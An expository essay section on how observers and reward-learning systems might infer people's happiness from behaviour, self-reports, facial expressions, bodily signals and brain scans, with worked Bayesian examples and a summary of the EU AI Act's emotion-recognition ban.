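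The same is true of enjoyment. Suppose Tomas leaves a concert at the interval. He may dislike the music, or he may love it but believe his babysitter has to go home at nine. If he stays, he may be enjoying himself, or he may be bored but believe his wife would be hurt if he left. Neither leaving nor staying is enough to show whether he is enjoying the concert. An observer can rule out the babysitter by watching Tomas on a night when his children are away, but what he does that night will also have more than one possible explanation. Inferring both a reward function and a planner (the process that turns the reward function into actions) from behaviour raises a problem of the same form.

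In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser explains why adding "other things being equal" to each translation doesn't help. The link between pain and the desire to hide it is part of what both are, so an account that omits the link is incomplete, while one that includes it uses one mental word to explain another and seems circular.

The circle has a known way out, which is to define all the states together. *Behavior and Mental Content* (1991) takes this route for beliefs, desires and thoughts, and claims that the resulting theory still explains them in purely behavioural terms. Schlosser borrows a more formal version from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For pain it goes like this:

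There are internal states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that bodily damage tends to cause x₁, and x₁ tends to cause wincing, moaning, x₂ and x₃. A person is in pain if and only if they are in x₁.

Here x₂ stands for a desire to relieve the pain and x₃ for a belief about how to do it, but the definition never uses the words "desire" or "belief". Schlosser argues that behaviourists can adopt this definition if they let the xs stand for whatever inside a person underlies their dispositions, as a glass's molecular structure underlies its fragility. He still rejects behaviourism, because he thinks it cannot account for inner speech and mental images.

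A joint definition removes the circle, but an observer still can't tell which combination of states a person is in. Tomas's early exit fits dislike if he has one set of beliefs and delight if he has another. The definition also refers to internal states, which a record of behaviour does not contain. The holism objection therefore matters in practice whether or not behaviourism is true, because an observer can infer a feeling from someone's behaviour only by assuming something about what else that person believes and wants.

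### A survey of people who can hardly move

Super-Spartans can show their feelings but choose not to, whereas people with locked-in syndrome are conscious but unable to speak or move their arms and legs, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. In the classic form they can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and a helper can turn these movements into letters or answers. Their condition is a good test of how much harder it is to judge someone's happiness when most of the ordinary signs are gone.

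For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association in January 2008. The patients filled in a questionnaire with the help of someone close to them. They rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, their memory of the best period before the syndrome. This scale was meant to discourage patients from comparing themselves with other patients.

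Ninety-one people replied, or 54 percent. The researchers excluded 26 of them for missing answers, including 21 who gave no well-being rating. They counted patients as happy if their rating was 0 or more. Of the remaining 65, 47 (72 percent) counted as happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28 percent) as unhappy, with a median of −4. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, quotes press figures in which 38 patients gave a rating above 0. This implies that nine of the "happy" patients gave a rating of exactly 0, halfway between their best and worst times. If those nine are not counted as happy, the happy share falls to 58 percent.

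The missing answers matter more, because usable ratings came from just under 40 percent of the people invited. Practical Ethics therefore rejects headlines saying that most locked-in patients are happy. The share of those invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28 percent, if all 103 people without a usable rating were unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues suspect that the true figure is lower than their 72 percent, because people with a poor quality of life may have been less likely to reply, and those who replied but skipped the quality-of-life questions had more pain.

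The sample also differs from the popular picture of the syndrome. The patients had lived with it for between one and 28 years, with a median of eight. About 55 percent had recovered some speech and 70 percent some movement in their limbs. Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, which could mean that people adapt or that unhappy patients die sooner. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 percent of 39 patients followed from 2007 to 2013 reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved, which is some evidence for adaptation, or at least stability.

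Even with these weaknesses, the survey undermines the assumption that a person who can do almost nothing must be miserable. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, report that earlier studies found that patients' quality of life was better than carers and relatives assumed. Outsiders can also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those 25 said they did not tell clinical staff. Unlike the X-worlders, they disclosed their pain when a researcher asked.

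The patients' ratings are themselves behaviour, so the survey doesn't refute behaviourism. Others can observe a blink that picks out +3 just as they can observe a smile, and a behaviourist can say that these patients now show their happiness by blinking. But the survey does show that an observer who relied on posture, movement and tone of voice would have missed nearly everything, and that even a very limited means of communication can be enough to answer a question.

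Interpreting the patients' answers requires the kind of assumptions that the holism objection predicts. Bruno and colleagues warn that patients who depend on a helper to communicate may say what the helper would like to hear. Patients may also remember their earlier life as better than it was, which would lower their present ratings. Only about half of the patients who rated themselves as happy wanted to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. This may mean that some of them were less happy than their ratings suggested, or that a happy person can be ready to die. Bruno and colleagues say only that it complicates the interpretation.

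Practical Ethics adds that the survey could include only people who were able to communicate in some way. People who cannot even move their eyes are the closest real equivalent to the Weather Watchers. Others can learn nothing about how they feel from their behaviour, although brain scans have detected awareness in some unresponsive patients.

### How people know what others feel

Philosophers have asked how anyone knows that other people have minds at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes this question from everyday doubt about what a particular person is thinking or feeling. When we wonder whether Tomas enjoyed the concert, for example, we take it for granted that he has feelings. The philosophical doubt is broader, because it includes the possibility that everyone else is an automaton with no thoughts or feelings.

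Reward learning needs to answer only the everyday doubt about which feelings and wants users have, because its designers already assume that users have some. The difference between knowing that someone has feelings and knowing which ones changes how one should judge the traditional accounts of how people know other minds. An account can give good grounds for thinking that a locked-in patient feels something without giving any for thinking that she is happy.

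The oldest of these accounts is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in 1865. I know that I have feelings and that they cause me to act in certain ways. Other people have bodies like mine and act in similar ways, so they probably have feelings too. Critics object that this generalises from a single case and that nobody can check the conclusion. When the argument is applied to the everyday doubt, the problem is that people differ. Healthy people who imagine having locked-in syndrome tend to imagine despair, and *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* cites the patients' own ratings as a reason to distrust such intuitions.

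Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe. Similarly, the hypothesis that other people have feelings explains their behaviour better than rival hypotheses, such as the idea that God controls everyone else's movements. Unlike the argument from analogy, this inference can apply to people or animals whose reactions are quite unlike one's own. Putnam's brain-wave example relies on it. It also helps with the everyday doubt whenever one explanation is clearly better than the others. But when Tomas leaves early, dislike and the babysitter explain his departure equally well. Andrew Melnyk has argued that gross behaviour can't support even the belief that other people have minds unless people add what they know from their own case.

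Other philosophers deny that people usually infer feelings. John McDowell holds that one can literally perceive in someone's face that they are in pain. Fred Dretske makes a more modest claim. A person can see *that* a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. Similarly, she can see that Tom is angry without seeing the anger, provided that he would not look angry to her unless he was. Tom's wife may meet this condition when a stranger doesn't. Both accounts allow for mistakes, since Tom may be pretending. Dretske's condition is useful for working out when a sign is trustworthy and how it can stop being so. If Tom discovers that he gets his way whenever he looks angry, he may start to look angry when he isn't.

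Finally, people can be told how others feel. Anil Gomes has argued that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge of other minds, so that someone can learn how a friend feels from what she says even without any other way of finding out. This addresses the everyday doubt directly, because the friend usually says which particular state she is in. But it depends on her sincerity, and Putnam points out that behaviourists cannot assume that sincerity is outwardly observable. A listener has to trust the speaker or find another reason to think she means what she says.

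### What a machine without feelings could use

These accounts were written with human observers in mind, so applying them to AI systems is an inference. If a reward-learning system has no feelings, it cannot use the argument from analogy, because it has no case of its own to generalise from. Its designers can build in what they know from having feelings themselves, but the system then inherits their mistakes, including their mistaken ideas about people unlike them.

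Psychologists also disagree about how people work out each other's thoughts. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as models and imagine being in the other person's situation. According to the rival "theory-theory", they apply general knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. A machine without feelings could not simulate a feeling by having it, but it could apply that kind of knowledge.

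That makes inference to the best explanation the machine's most natural method. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule to infer rewards from choices already follows this method, because it favours the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The quantity it infers explains choices but may not be pleasure, since a person can want something without liking it. If Melnyk is right that people rely on their own case to fill this sort of gap, the machine needs another way to fill it.

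Dretske's condition doesn't require the observer to have feelings, so a camera and a classifier could meet it if the classifier reported anger only when Tom was angry. McDowell's version is harder for a machine to meet because it relies on the observer's experience. But the classifier's designers would still have to check its reports against how Tom actually felt, and the obvious way to find that out is to ask him.

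Testimony therefore matters more for a machine than for a human observer, who can also draw on their own experience. But taking a report at face value isn't enough. If two locked-in patients both blink to choose +3, they may still not be equally happy. To compare how they feel, the system would also need information about how good each patient's best years were and whether either patient was trying to avoid upsetting the questioner.

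## Facial expressions as evidence of happiness

Locked-in patients can blink to answer questions, but most other people's faces reveal something about how they feel without anyone asking. This makes the face an attractive source of data for a machine. Microsoft once advertised software that would take video of a face as input and return confidence scores for happiness and several other emotions. The company claimed on its website that particular expressions communicate these emotions in every culture. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human expressions of happiness.

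In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for inferring emotions from facial expressions. They concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or distinctively enough for an observer to infer happiness from the face.

### From happy people who smile to smiling people who are happy

A psychologist who shows people a funny film and counts the smiles is estimating P(smile | happy), the share of happy moments that come with a smile. An observer who sees a smile wants to know P(happy | smile), the share of smiles that come with happiness. These two probabilities can be very different. For example, almost everyone with measles has a fever, but few people with a fever have measles.

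Barrett and colleagues set four tests that an expression must pass before anyone can use it to infer an emotion:

- reliability, meaning that the expression occurs often when the person has the emotion;
- specificity, meaning that it rarely occurs when the person doesn't have the emotion;
- generalisability, meaning that both results hold for other people, situations and cultures;
- validity, meaning that the person really is in the emotional state that the researchers think they are in.

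For reliability and specificity, they treat rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

Validity is the hardest to test, because researchers have to know how someone feels before they can check whether the face shows it. Most studies compare the face with what participants say they feel, or assume that a given film makes people happy. Heart rate and skin conductance depend less on judgement, but no known pattern in them identifies a single emotion. So a study of smiling usually measures how well one sign of happiness agrees with another.

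### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hotel points a camera at its guests as they check out. Before looking at a guest's face, the hotel puts the probability that the guest is happy at 0.60. Guests smile in 40 percent of happy moments and in 20 percent of other moments, mostly out of politeness. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a smiling guest is happy:

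P(happy | smile) = (0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75

For a guest who doesn't smile, it gives:

P(happy | no smile) = (0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.36 / 0.68 ≈ 0.53

A smile therefore raises the probability by 15 percentage points, while a straight face lowers it by only about 7 because most happy guests have a straight face too.

How much the hotel can infer from a smile depends on the ratio of the smiling rate in happy moments to the rate in other moments, which here is 2. Suppose guests smiled in only 10 percent of happy moments but in 1 percent of other moments. Smiling would then fail the reliability test badly, but seeing a smile would still raise the probability that a guest was happy to 0.94. If guests smiled at the receptionist 40 percent of the time whether or not they were happy, the hotel could infer nothing about their happiness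 from a smile.

The hotel's owners may not need to know whether any particular guest is happy, and may hope that mistakes about individuals will average out over a million guests. With the original numbers, 32 percent of guests smile, and the owners can calculate from this that 60 percent are happy. But suppose they hire a receptionist who tells jokes, and unhappy guests start smiling 30 percent of the time instead of 20. Now 36 percent of guests smile. If the owners still use the old rates, they will calculate that 80 percent are happy, although nobody is any happier. Filming another million guests would make the owners more confident in this figure without correcting it.

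### How often happy people smile

Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols have combined the results of many studies that tested whether happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise each came with the facial expression traditionally associated with it. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2018 version of this meta-analysis, which covered 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31. In studies that counted how often the predicted expression occurred, it appeared about 22 percent of the time.

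Those averages cover all six emotions. For single emotions, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.45 and the proportions from 11 to 35 percent, so the figures for happiness were at most 0.45 and 35 percent. In the published version, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), the full expression accompanied its emotion 13 percent of the time, or 23 percent if partial expressions also counted.

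Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They noted that the effects were larger than 76 percent of those found by earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded studies of amusement, and studies that compare a person's expressions at different moments, from their main analysis of happiness. They argued that including these studies would have made the effects even larger.

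Much of this disagreement is about how the numbers should be used. A correlation of 0.31 is good evidence that emotions and expressions go together. But it also means that one measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other, so judgments about any one person can easily be wrong.

The objection about amusement matters more for happiness. In *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, Reisenzein and colleagues (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found that smiling was closely linked to amusement in several of them, but that its link to other pleasant emotions was weak to moderate. They concluded that neither weak emotions nor people hiding their emotions seemed able to account for the mismatches.

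A more recent paper, *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (2025), also supports the link with amusement. Participants listened to jokes and rated how funny they were from 1 to 5, while researchers recorded electrical activity in the muscles used to smile. The funnier someone found a joke, the more the activity rose. This link was strongest when people were trying not to laugh, so even a slight twitch in someone keeping a straight face can be a sign of amusement.

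A smile can be quite good evidence that someone found a joke funny, but it is weaker evidence that they are happy overall, because people also laugh at jokes when their lives are going badly.

### Smiles without happiness

Durán and Fernández-Dols could not give an overall figure for specificity because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without having the associated emotion. In the hotel example, this is the 20 percent rate at which guests smile when they aren't happy. Without that rate, an observer who knew exactly how often happy people smile still couldn't judge how strongly a smile indicates happiness.

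The few direct comparisons are not encouraging. For *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, researchers filmed Dutch and Chinese children who had won or lost a game, alone or in pairs. The children smiled in 92 of 126 usable recordings, 47 after a win and 45 after a loss. Some of the losers may have enjoyed the game anyway, so this doesn't prove that 45 unhappy children smiled. But using the smiles to guess who had won would have been hardly more accurate than tossing a coin.

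Many psychologists have hoped that the Duchenne smile would be more trustworthy. In this smile, the muscles around the eyes raise the cheeks and wrinkle the skin at the corners of the eyes, while another muscle pulls up the corners of the mouth. It is reputed to be the spontaneous sign of real happiness, but Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced it on purpose when they weren't happy.

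Two field studies examined judo fighters who had just won their matches, when one would expect them to be quite happy. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. All eight smiles in the smaller study occurred while the fighter was interacting with someone. Engagement with the audience predicted these smiles better than self-reported happiness did.

Smiles can mislead observers about how someone feels. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which researchers at a major airport asked 110 passengers who had just reported missing bags to rate their own feelings. The airline's agents also rated the passengers' feelings, and judges rated 40 of the passengers from video. Both the agents and the judges thought passengers with supposedly genuine smiles were in good humour,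 but these smiles were only weakly related to how good-humoured the passengers said they were.

This is a problem for anyone who trains software on faces that onlookers have labelled. The software could match the onlookers' labels perfectly and still be wrong about whether the passengers were happy, because it would have learned which faces look happy to other people.

### Which pleasant feelings come with a smile

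Most of this research treats happiness as one emotion. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) instead studied 22 pleasant emotions, including amusement, gratitude, relief and awe. They recruited 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34 and gave them three days to think of a time when they had felt each emotion. In the laboratory, each participant sat alone and told the stories to a camera. They then watched the recordings and chose, for each emotion, the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed it most strongly. This produced 3,541 clips.

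Software coded 25 facial movements in every clip. Manokara, a trained coder, also coded 264 of the clips by hand, and the team kept the ten movements, including smiling, for which the software's coding matched his well enough. They then tested whether each movement was more common for a given emotion than expected from its overall frequency across all 22 emotions.

People smiled more when they talked about eight of the emotions: amusement, elation, excitement, pleasant surprise, tenderness, triumph, sensory pleasure and pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Nine others came with different movements. For example, people raised their eyebrows when they talked about hope and their chins when they talked about determination. None of the ten movements was distinctive of the remaining five emotions, which included awe and admiration.

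Manokara and colleagues were looking for more smiling than the average for the whole collection, so this result doesn't show that grateful people don't smile. People smiled in 89 percent of the clips about amusement, which was 21 percent above the rate for the whole collection and implies a rate of roughly 74 percent across all the clips. Smiling was common throughout, and the effects were small, as Manokara and colleagues acknowledge.

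The study included no unpleasant feelings, so it is better evidence about which pleasant feelings look alike than about how to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. The 74 percent figure also can't show how often happy people smile in daily life, because the participants had picked their most expressive moments.

Manokara and colleagues suggest that smiling may be typical of excited pleasure, which is about the present, whereas gratitude is about the past and hope is about the future. If they are right, a system that counted smiles would slightly favour jokes and treats over a reassuring letter from the hospital, even if the letter mattered more to the person reading it.

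### The case for reading faces

The best test of whether expressions are universal would be to measure spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies, but Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that had done this systematically. The nearest they found was an experiment by the psychologist Paul Ekman, who asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story. He then showed videos of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students recognised the intended happiness 73 percent of the time, more often than any other emotion, but fear only 18 percent.

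This suggests that Americans and the Fore share an idea of what a happy face looks like. It doesn't show how often the Fore smile when they are happy, because people can pose an expression that they rarely make spontaneously.

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to look for regularities in everyday expressions across six million videos from 144 countries. They found that each of 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and that about 70 percent of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. This result would be hard to explain if facial expressions were mostly noise or if every culture had invented its own. But the study linked expressions to situations, not to people's reports of their feelings. A video of a wedding guest smiling would look the same whether she was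 happy or was smiling because people are supposed to smile at weddings.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which Barrett herself worked on, analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching someone back a Porsche into his Harley. Happiness was one of only three emotions, out of 13, that the actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. Even so, one group of similar poses, with raised cheeks and upturned mouths, came from scenarios that other people had rated as evoking interest, pride or surprise as well as happiness. Reading the scenarios also changed which emotions viewers saw in the faces.

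The actors posed for still photographs, which leave out much of what people use in conversation. Scherer and colleagues complain that most research on facial expressions has used such photographs, even though movement helps people tell spontaneous expressions from posed ones. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that a commentary on Barrett's review proposed measuring the voice, the head and the rest of the body along with the face. This could help identify smiles of embarrassment, for example. In one description that Barrett and colleagues reproduce, embarrassed people control their smiles, turn their heads and look down. Software that examined only the mouth would miss the turned head and lowered gaze.

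Suppose the camera in the hotel example could also use voice and posture to recognise and ignore half of the polite smiles. The remaining smiles would occur in 40 percent of happy moments and 10 percent of other moments, and each would raise the probability of happiness to 0.86 instead of 0.75. The extra sensors still could not detect happiness in guests who showed no sign of it.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of facial movements depends heavily on context, which a camera in a lobby usually lacks. Designers could supply some of that context if they were willing to collect much more data about everyone who walks past.

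### The European Union's ban on inferring emotions

European legislators have acted on some of these doubts. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. For example, an employer may not use AI to judge from webcam video whether call-centre staff are happy.

The Act makes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. It also doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a camera that warns a tired driver is not inferring an emotion under the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so the ban doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood only from the wording of emails.

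The legislators gave their reasons in recital 44, part of the Act's introductory text. They cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems and noted that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. They listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three problems in almost the same words five years earlier.

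Those problems also arise when the camera is in a shop, but outside work and education the Act generally allows emotion recognition. It classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses the system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act treats work and education differently partly because employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching. An employee who dislikes being assessed by a camera can't avoid it as easily as a customer, who can go to another shop.

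The Act also distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. Software that only counts smiles is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, but it becomes one if someone uses the count to infer how people feel.

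## Bodily and brain signals as evidence of happiness

People can smile out of politeness, but they have much less control over their pulse or the sweat on their palms. A skin sensor might therefore reveal whether someone is happy when a camera can't. This would work only if happiness had a bodily pattern that other states don't share, and if researchers could identify that pattern.

### The search for emotional fingerprints

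The autonomic nervous system regulates heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and other functions, mostly without conscious control. According to an old idea in psychology, each emotion produces its own pattern in this system. Like prints of the same finger, the pattern may vary a little between occasions but should be similar enough to identify the emotion. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this idea against the view that the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. On that view, someone who shouts in anger and someone who freezes in anger should have different bodily responses, and either response could also occur in another emotion.

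The analysis combined about 200 laboratory studies published between 1950 and 2013, with 8,443 participants. In each study, researchers tried to make healthy adults feel a particular emotion, for instance by showing them a film, and measured how much their bodily signals changed from a resting baseline. The analysis covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral condition. Of the 739 results, 99 were for happiness, and these came from 26 studies.

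Across the emotions, 59.4 percent of the bodily measures rose on average, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies, and the method used to induce it explained little of the variation. In one study, heart rate rose sharply when people were happy and even more when they were sad, while in another it fell slightly when they were happy. The averages for happiness are probably also too high. When Siegel and colleagues modelled a strong bias towards publishing significant results, the average effect for happiness shrank by 44 percent.

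Measures that fail individually might still work together, so the team also trained a classifier on all of them. It labelled anger correctly fairly often, but it labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often. The team also used an algorithm to group the results without emotion labels. The groups hardly matched the emotions, scoring about 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These two tests are weaker than the main analysis because most studies had measured only a few signals, so the team had to estimate more than half of the values.

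Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from 134 publications, finding considerable specificity when subtypes of each emotion are separated. Disgust at contamination, for example, would have a different pattern from disgust at a mutilated body. Siegel and colleagues object that she reported the most common response to each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. They have their own theory to defend, though, since the rival view is that of Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of their two senior authors, who also led the sceptical review of facial expressions.

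Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions* that it was still unclear whether pleasant emotions come with different autonomic responses. They gathered 180 studies of 11 such emotions, including amusement, gratitude and pride.

Even if Kreibig is right, her result is less useful to a machine than it sounds. If a sensor can recognise disgust only after someone has specified the kind of disgust, it also requires information about what the person is looking at. A system with that information can already make a decent guess at the emotion without the sensor.

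### Pleasantness, arousal and wristbands

A reward-learning system may not need to distinguish pride from gratitude. If its designers care about felt happiness, it only needs to estimate how pleasant the person's experience is, and Siegel and colleagues deliberately left that question for another paper.

Some signals are better evidence of happiness than others. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* summarises earlier findings that heart rate and facial muscle activity are related to whether an emotion is pleasant, while skin conductance (a measure of sweating) and pupil size are more closely related to arousal, or how worked up the person is. Winning a bet and narrowly missing a lorry can both make someone sweat. When someone is content, the nerves that excitement activates calm down. A contented person would therefore score lower than an excited one on a sensor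 that measured only arousal, and might score lower than a frightened one too.

Heart rate may carry more information about pleasantness, but it also rises with exertion, coffee and illness. These are less of a problem in a laboratory, where the participant usually sits still and the experimenter has a baseline from a few minutes earlier, than for a wristband worn all day. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies that recorded people in daily life, so their results don't show how well a wristband would work. Their rival theory gives a reason for pessimism, because it ties the heart's activity to the energy an action requires, whatever the person feels.

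A wristband meant to predict mood for new users also needs to be tested on people whose data was not used to train it. Suppose Amara rates her mood as 8 out of 10 on most days, and Ben rates his as 4. A program trained on both of them could learn to recognise each from their resting pulse, then predict 8 for Amara and 4 for Ben. It would look accurate on their data from the next month without detecting any change in mood. Testing it on a new person, Chloe, would reveal the problem. Researchers call this leaving one subject out, and without it, an accuracy figure is little evidence that the system will work for new users.

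### Reverse inference from brain activity

Brain scans are closer to the source of feelings than a pulse is, but the step from signal to feeling has the same logical form. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described the difficulty in 2006 under the name of reverse inference. Knowing how often a brain region is active during pleasure isn't the same as knowing how often its activity indicates pleasure, just as with smiles and happiness. If M is the mental state and A is activity in the region, Bayes' rule gives:

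P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

The difficulty comes from P(A | not M), the probability that the region is active when the person is in some other state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all scans are of people feeling pleasure. If a region is active in 80 percent of those scans and 60 percent of the others, seeing it active raises the probability of pleasure only from 50 to 57 percent. As with smiles, a region that was active less often, but almost only during pleasure, would be better evidence.

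Researchers can only estimate P(A | not M), the probability of brain activity A when mental state M is absent, from the other states they test. If a study showed people only puppies and car crashes, a brain region that responds to fur would seem to respond to pleasure.

No single brain region seems selective enough to identify an emotion. The amygdala and insula, where researchers long hoped to find fear and disgust, are involved in those emotions, but *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes the two regions as neither sufficient nor necessary for experiencing them. It predicts that happiness and the other emotions arise from interactions between networks that also serve attention and memory. Activity in the brain's reward areas may not identify happiness either. If Berridge and Robinson are right that wanting and liking can occur separately, this activity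 may mean that someone wants another cigarette, not that he is enjoying this one.

Newer methods use patterns across many brain regions or bodily signals, because a combination can be more selective than any of its parts. The formula still applies, with A standing for the decoder's output, so users still need to know how often the decoder gives that output for people who feel something else. A pattern also has to hold outside the experiment that produced it. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same films and music to induce emotions. In each, a combination of autonomic signals distinguished the emotions, but the combinations differed between the experiments. A decoder from either experiment could have been accurate for pleasant feelings in its own laboratory and still have failed in the other.

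### The calibration problem

Suppose someone did find a pattern that appeared in every laboratory. There would still be a problem in showing that it measured happiness.

1. To build a decoder, researchers record signals from many people and attach a label, such as "happy", to each recording.
2. The label comes either from what the person said or from what the experimenter meant the person to feel.
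3. Training makes the decoder agree with the labels as often as possible, and a test on new recordings counts how often it agrees with theirs.
4. The decoder's reported accuracy is therefore its rate of agreement with labels. It equals the rate at which the decoder is right about feelings only if the labels are right.

Labels can be wrong because people sometimes misreport their feelings, or because a film meant to cheer them up bores them instead. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that experimenters typically choose their emotion categories first, then look for clips or music that they expect to produce the most common examples of each. In the literature that Siegel and colleagues reviewed, one team could call a task a fear induction while another called a similar task an anger induction. Siegel's team kept the original labels, reasoning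 that a small change in procedure might change the emotion, but those labels still depend on the experimenters' judgment.

Suppose that each recording comes from someone who is either happy or unhappy, and that 80 percent of the labels are correct. A decoder that agrees with 80 percent of the labels in a test could then be right anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of the time. It is always right if it disagrees only with the wrong labels. If it disagrees only with correct labels, it repeats every mistake in the labels and adds as many of its own, so it is right 60 percent of the time.

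This doesn't mean that a decoder can never be better than its labels. Suppose its errors have nothing to do with theirs. If the labels are right with probability a and the decoder with probability d, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ad + (1 − a)(1 − d)

If the labels are right 80 percent of the time (a = 0.8) and the decoder agrees with them 74 percent of the time, then the decoder is right 90 percent of the time (d = 0.9), which makes it more accurate than the labels that trained it. But the calculation requires a value for a, which nobody can measure without knowing how people really feel. It also assumes that the decoder's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels.

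Statisticians can avoid needing a value for a by adding a third sign. Suppose self-reports agree with the decoder 74 percent of the time and with smiles 62 percent of the time, while the decoder and smiles agree 66 percent of the time. If the errors are unrelated, and each sign errs equally often in happy and unhappy cases, these figures fit self-reports that are 80 percent accurate, a decoder that is 90 percent accurate and smiles that are 70 percent accurate. They also fit accuracies of 20, 10 and 30 percent, so statisticians have to assume that the signs are better than guessing.

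That assumption seems safe enough, but unrelated errors are much less plausible. A man who wants to hide his misery will fake both the smile and the rating. If the strain of hiding it affects his pulse, the decoder will learn to count that strain as happiness, and collecting more data from people like him won't correct this.

The history of the thermometer gives some reason to hope that a decoder of happiness could one day correct self-reports. People first judged heat by touch, and thermometer readings had to match what they felt at least roughly before anyone would take them seriously. Yet when the same bath feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, everyone now trusts the thermometer. People came to trust it because different thermometers gave consistent readings and because those readings fit simple laws, such as those for the expansion of gases. People could in principle come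 to trust a decoder of happiness for the same reasons. So far, the autonomic evidence looks quite unlike early thermometry, because the patterns vary between studies and don't reappear even with the same films.

Putnam's scientists need a similar assumption when they take a code that works for ordinary people's brain waves and apply it to the X-worlders, who hide every sign of pain. They must assume that the same waves go with the same thoughts in both groups. This is reasonable, but the recordings alone don't establish it.

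### Patients who answer with their brains

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but never respond to anything said to them. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues put a young woman in this condition into a scanner and asked her sometimes to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. The two requests produced different patterns of brain activity, much like those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions. Later studies have found more patients who can do this.

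Most researchers accept such results as evidence of awareness, and the formula for reverse inference helps to explain why. Activity in a region involved in planning movement would show very little by itself. But it is hard to see how someone with no awareness would keep producing it for as long as the instruction required, stop when told to rest, and switch to a different pattern when asked about her house. The experiment's design makes P(A | not M) very small, so researchers don't need to find a region that is active only in conscious people. Critics have suggested that the words might trigger some of the activity automatically. This objection is relevant because it would mean that P(A | not M) is larger than it looks.

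There is no comparable experiment for happiness. A patient can imagine a tennis match when asked, but she can't be happy for thirty seconds on request. If the doctors asked her to recall a happy day, the scan might show that she had tried, even if she felt wretched about everything since. Her brain activity shows that there is someone whose happiness matters, but not whether she is happy. A failure to respond shows even less, since she may be asleep, deaf or unable to understand the language.

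But doctors can turn the tasks into a code, with tennis for yes and the house for no. They could then ask whether she is in pain or whether she is content. This would help the patient greatly, but her answer would still be a self-report, like a locked-in patient's blink, and would raise the usual questions about what she meant and whether she was sparing her family's feelings. A decoder meant to detect her happiness without asking her would have no labels from her, so its users would have to assume that her injured brain expresses happiness as other people's brains do.

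### Using brain signals to train robots

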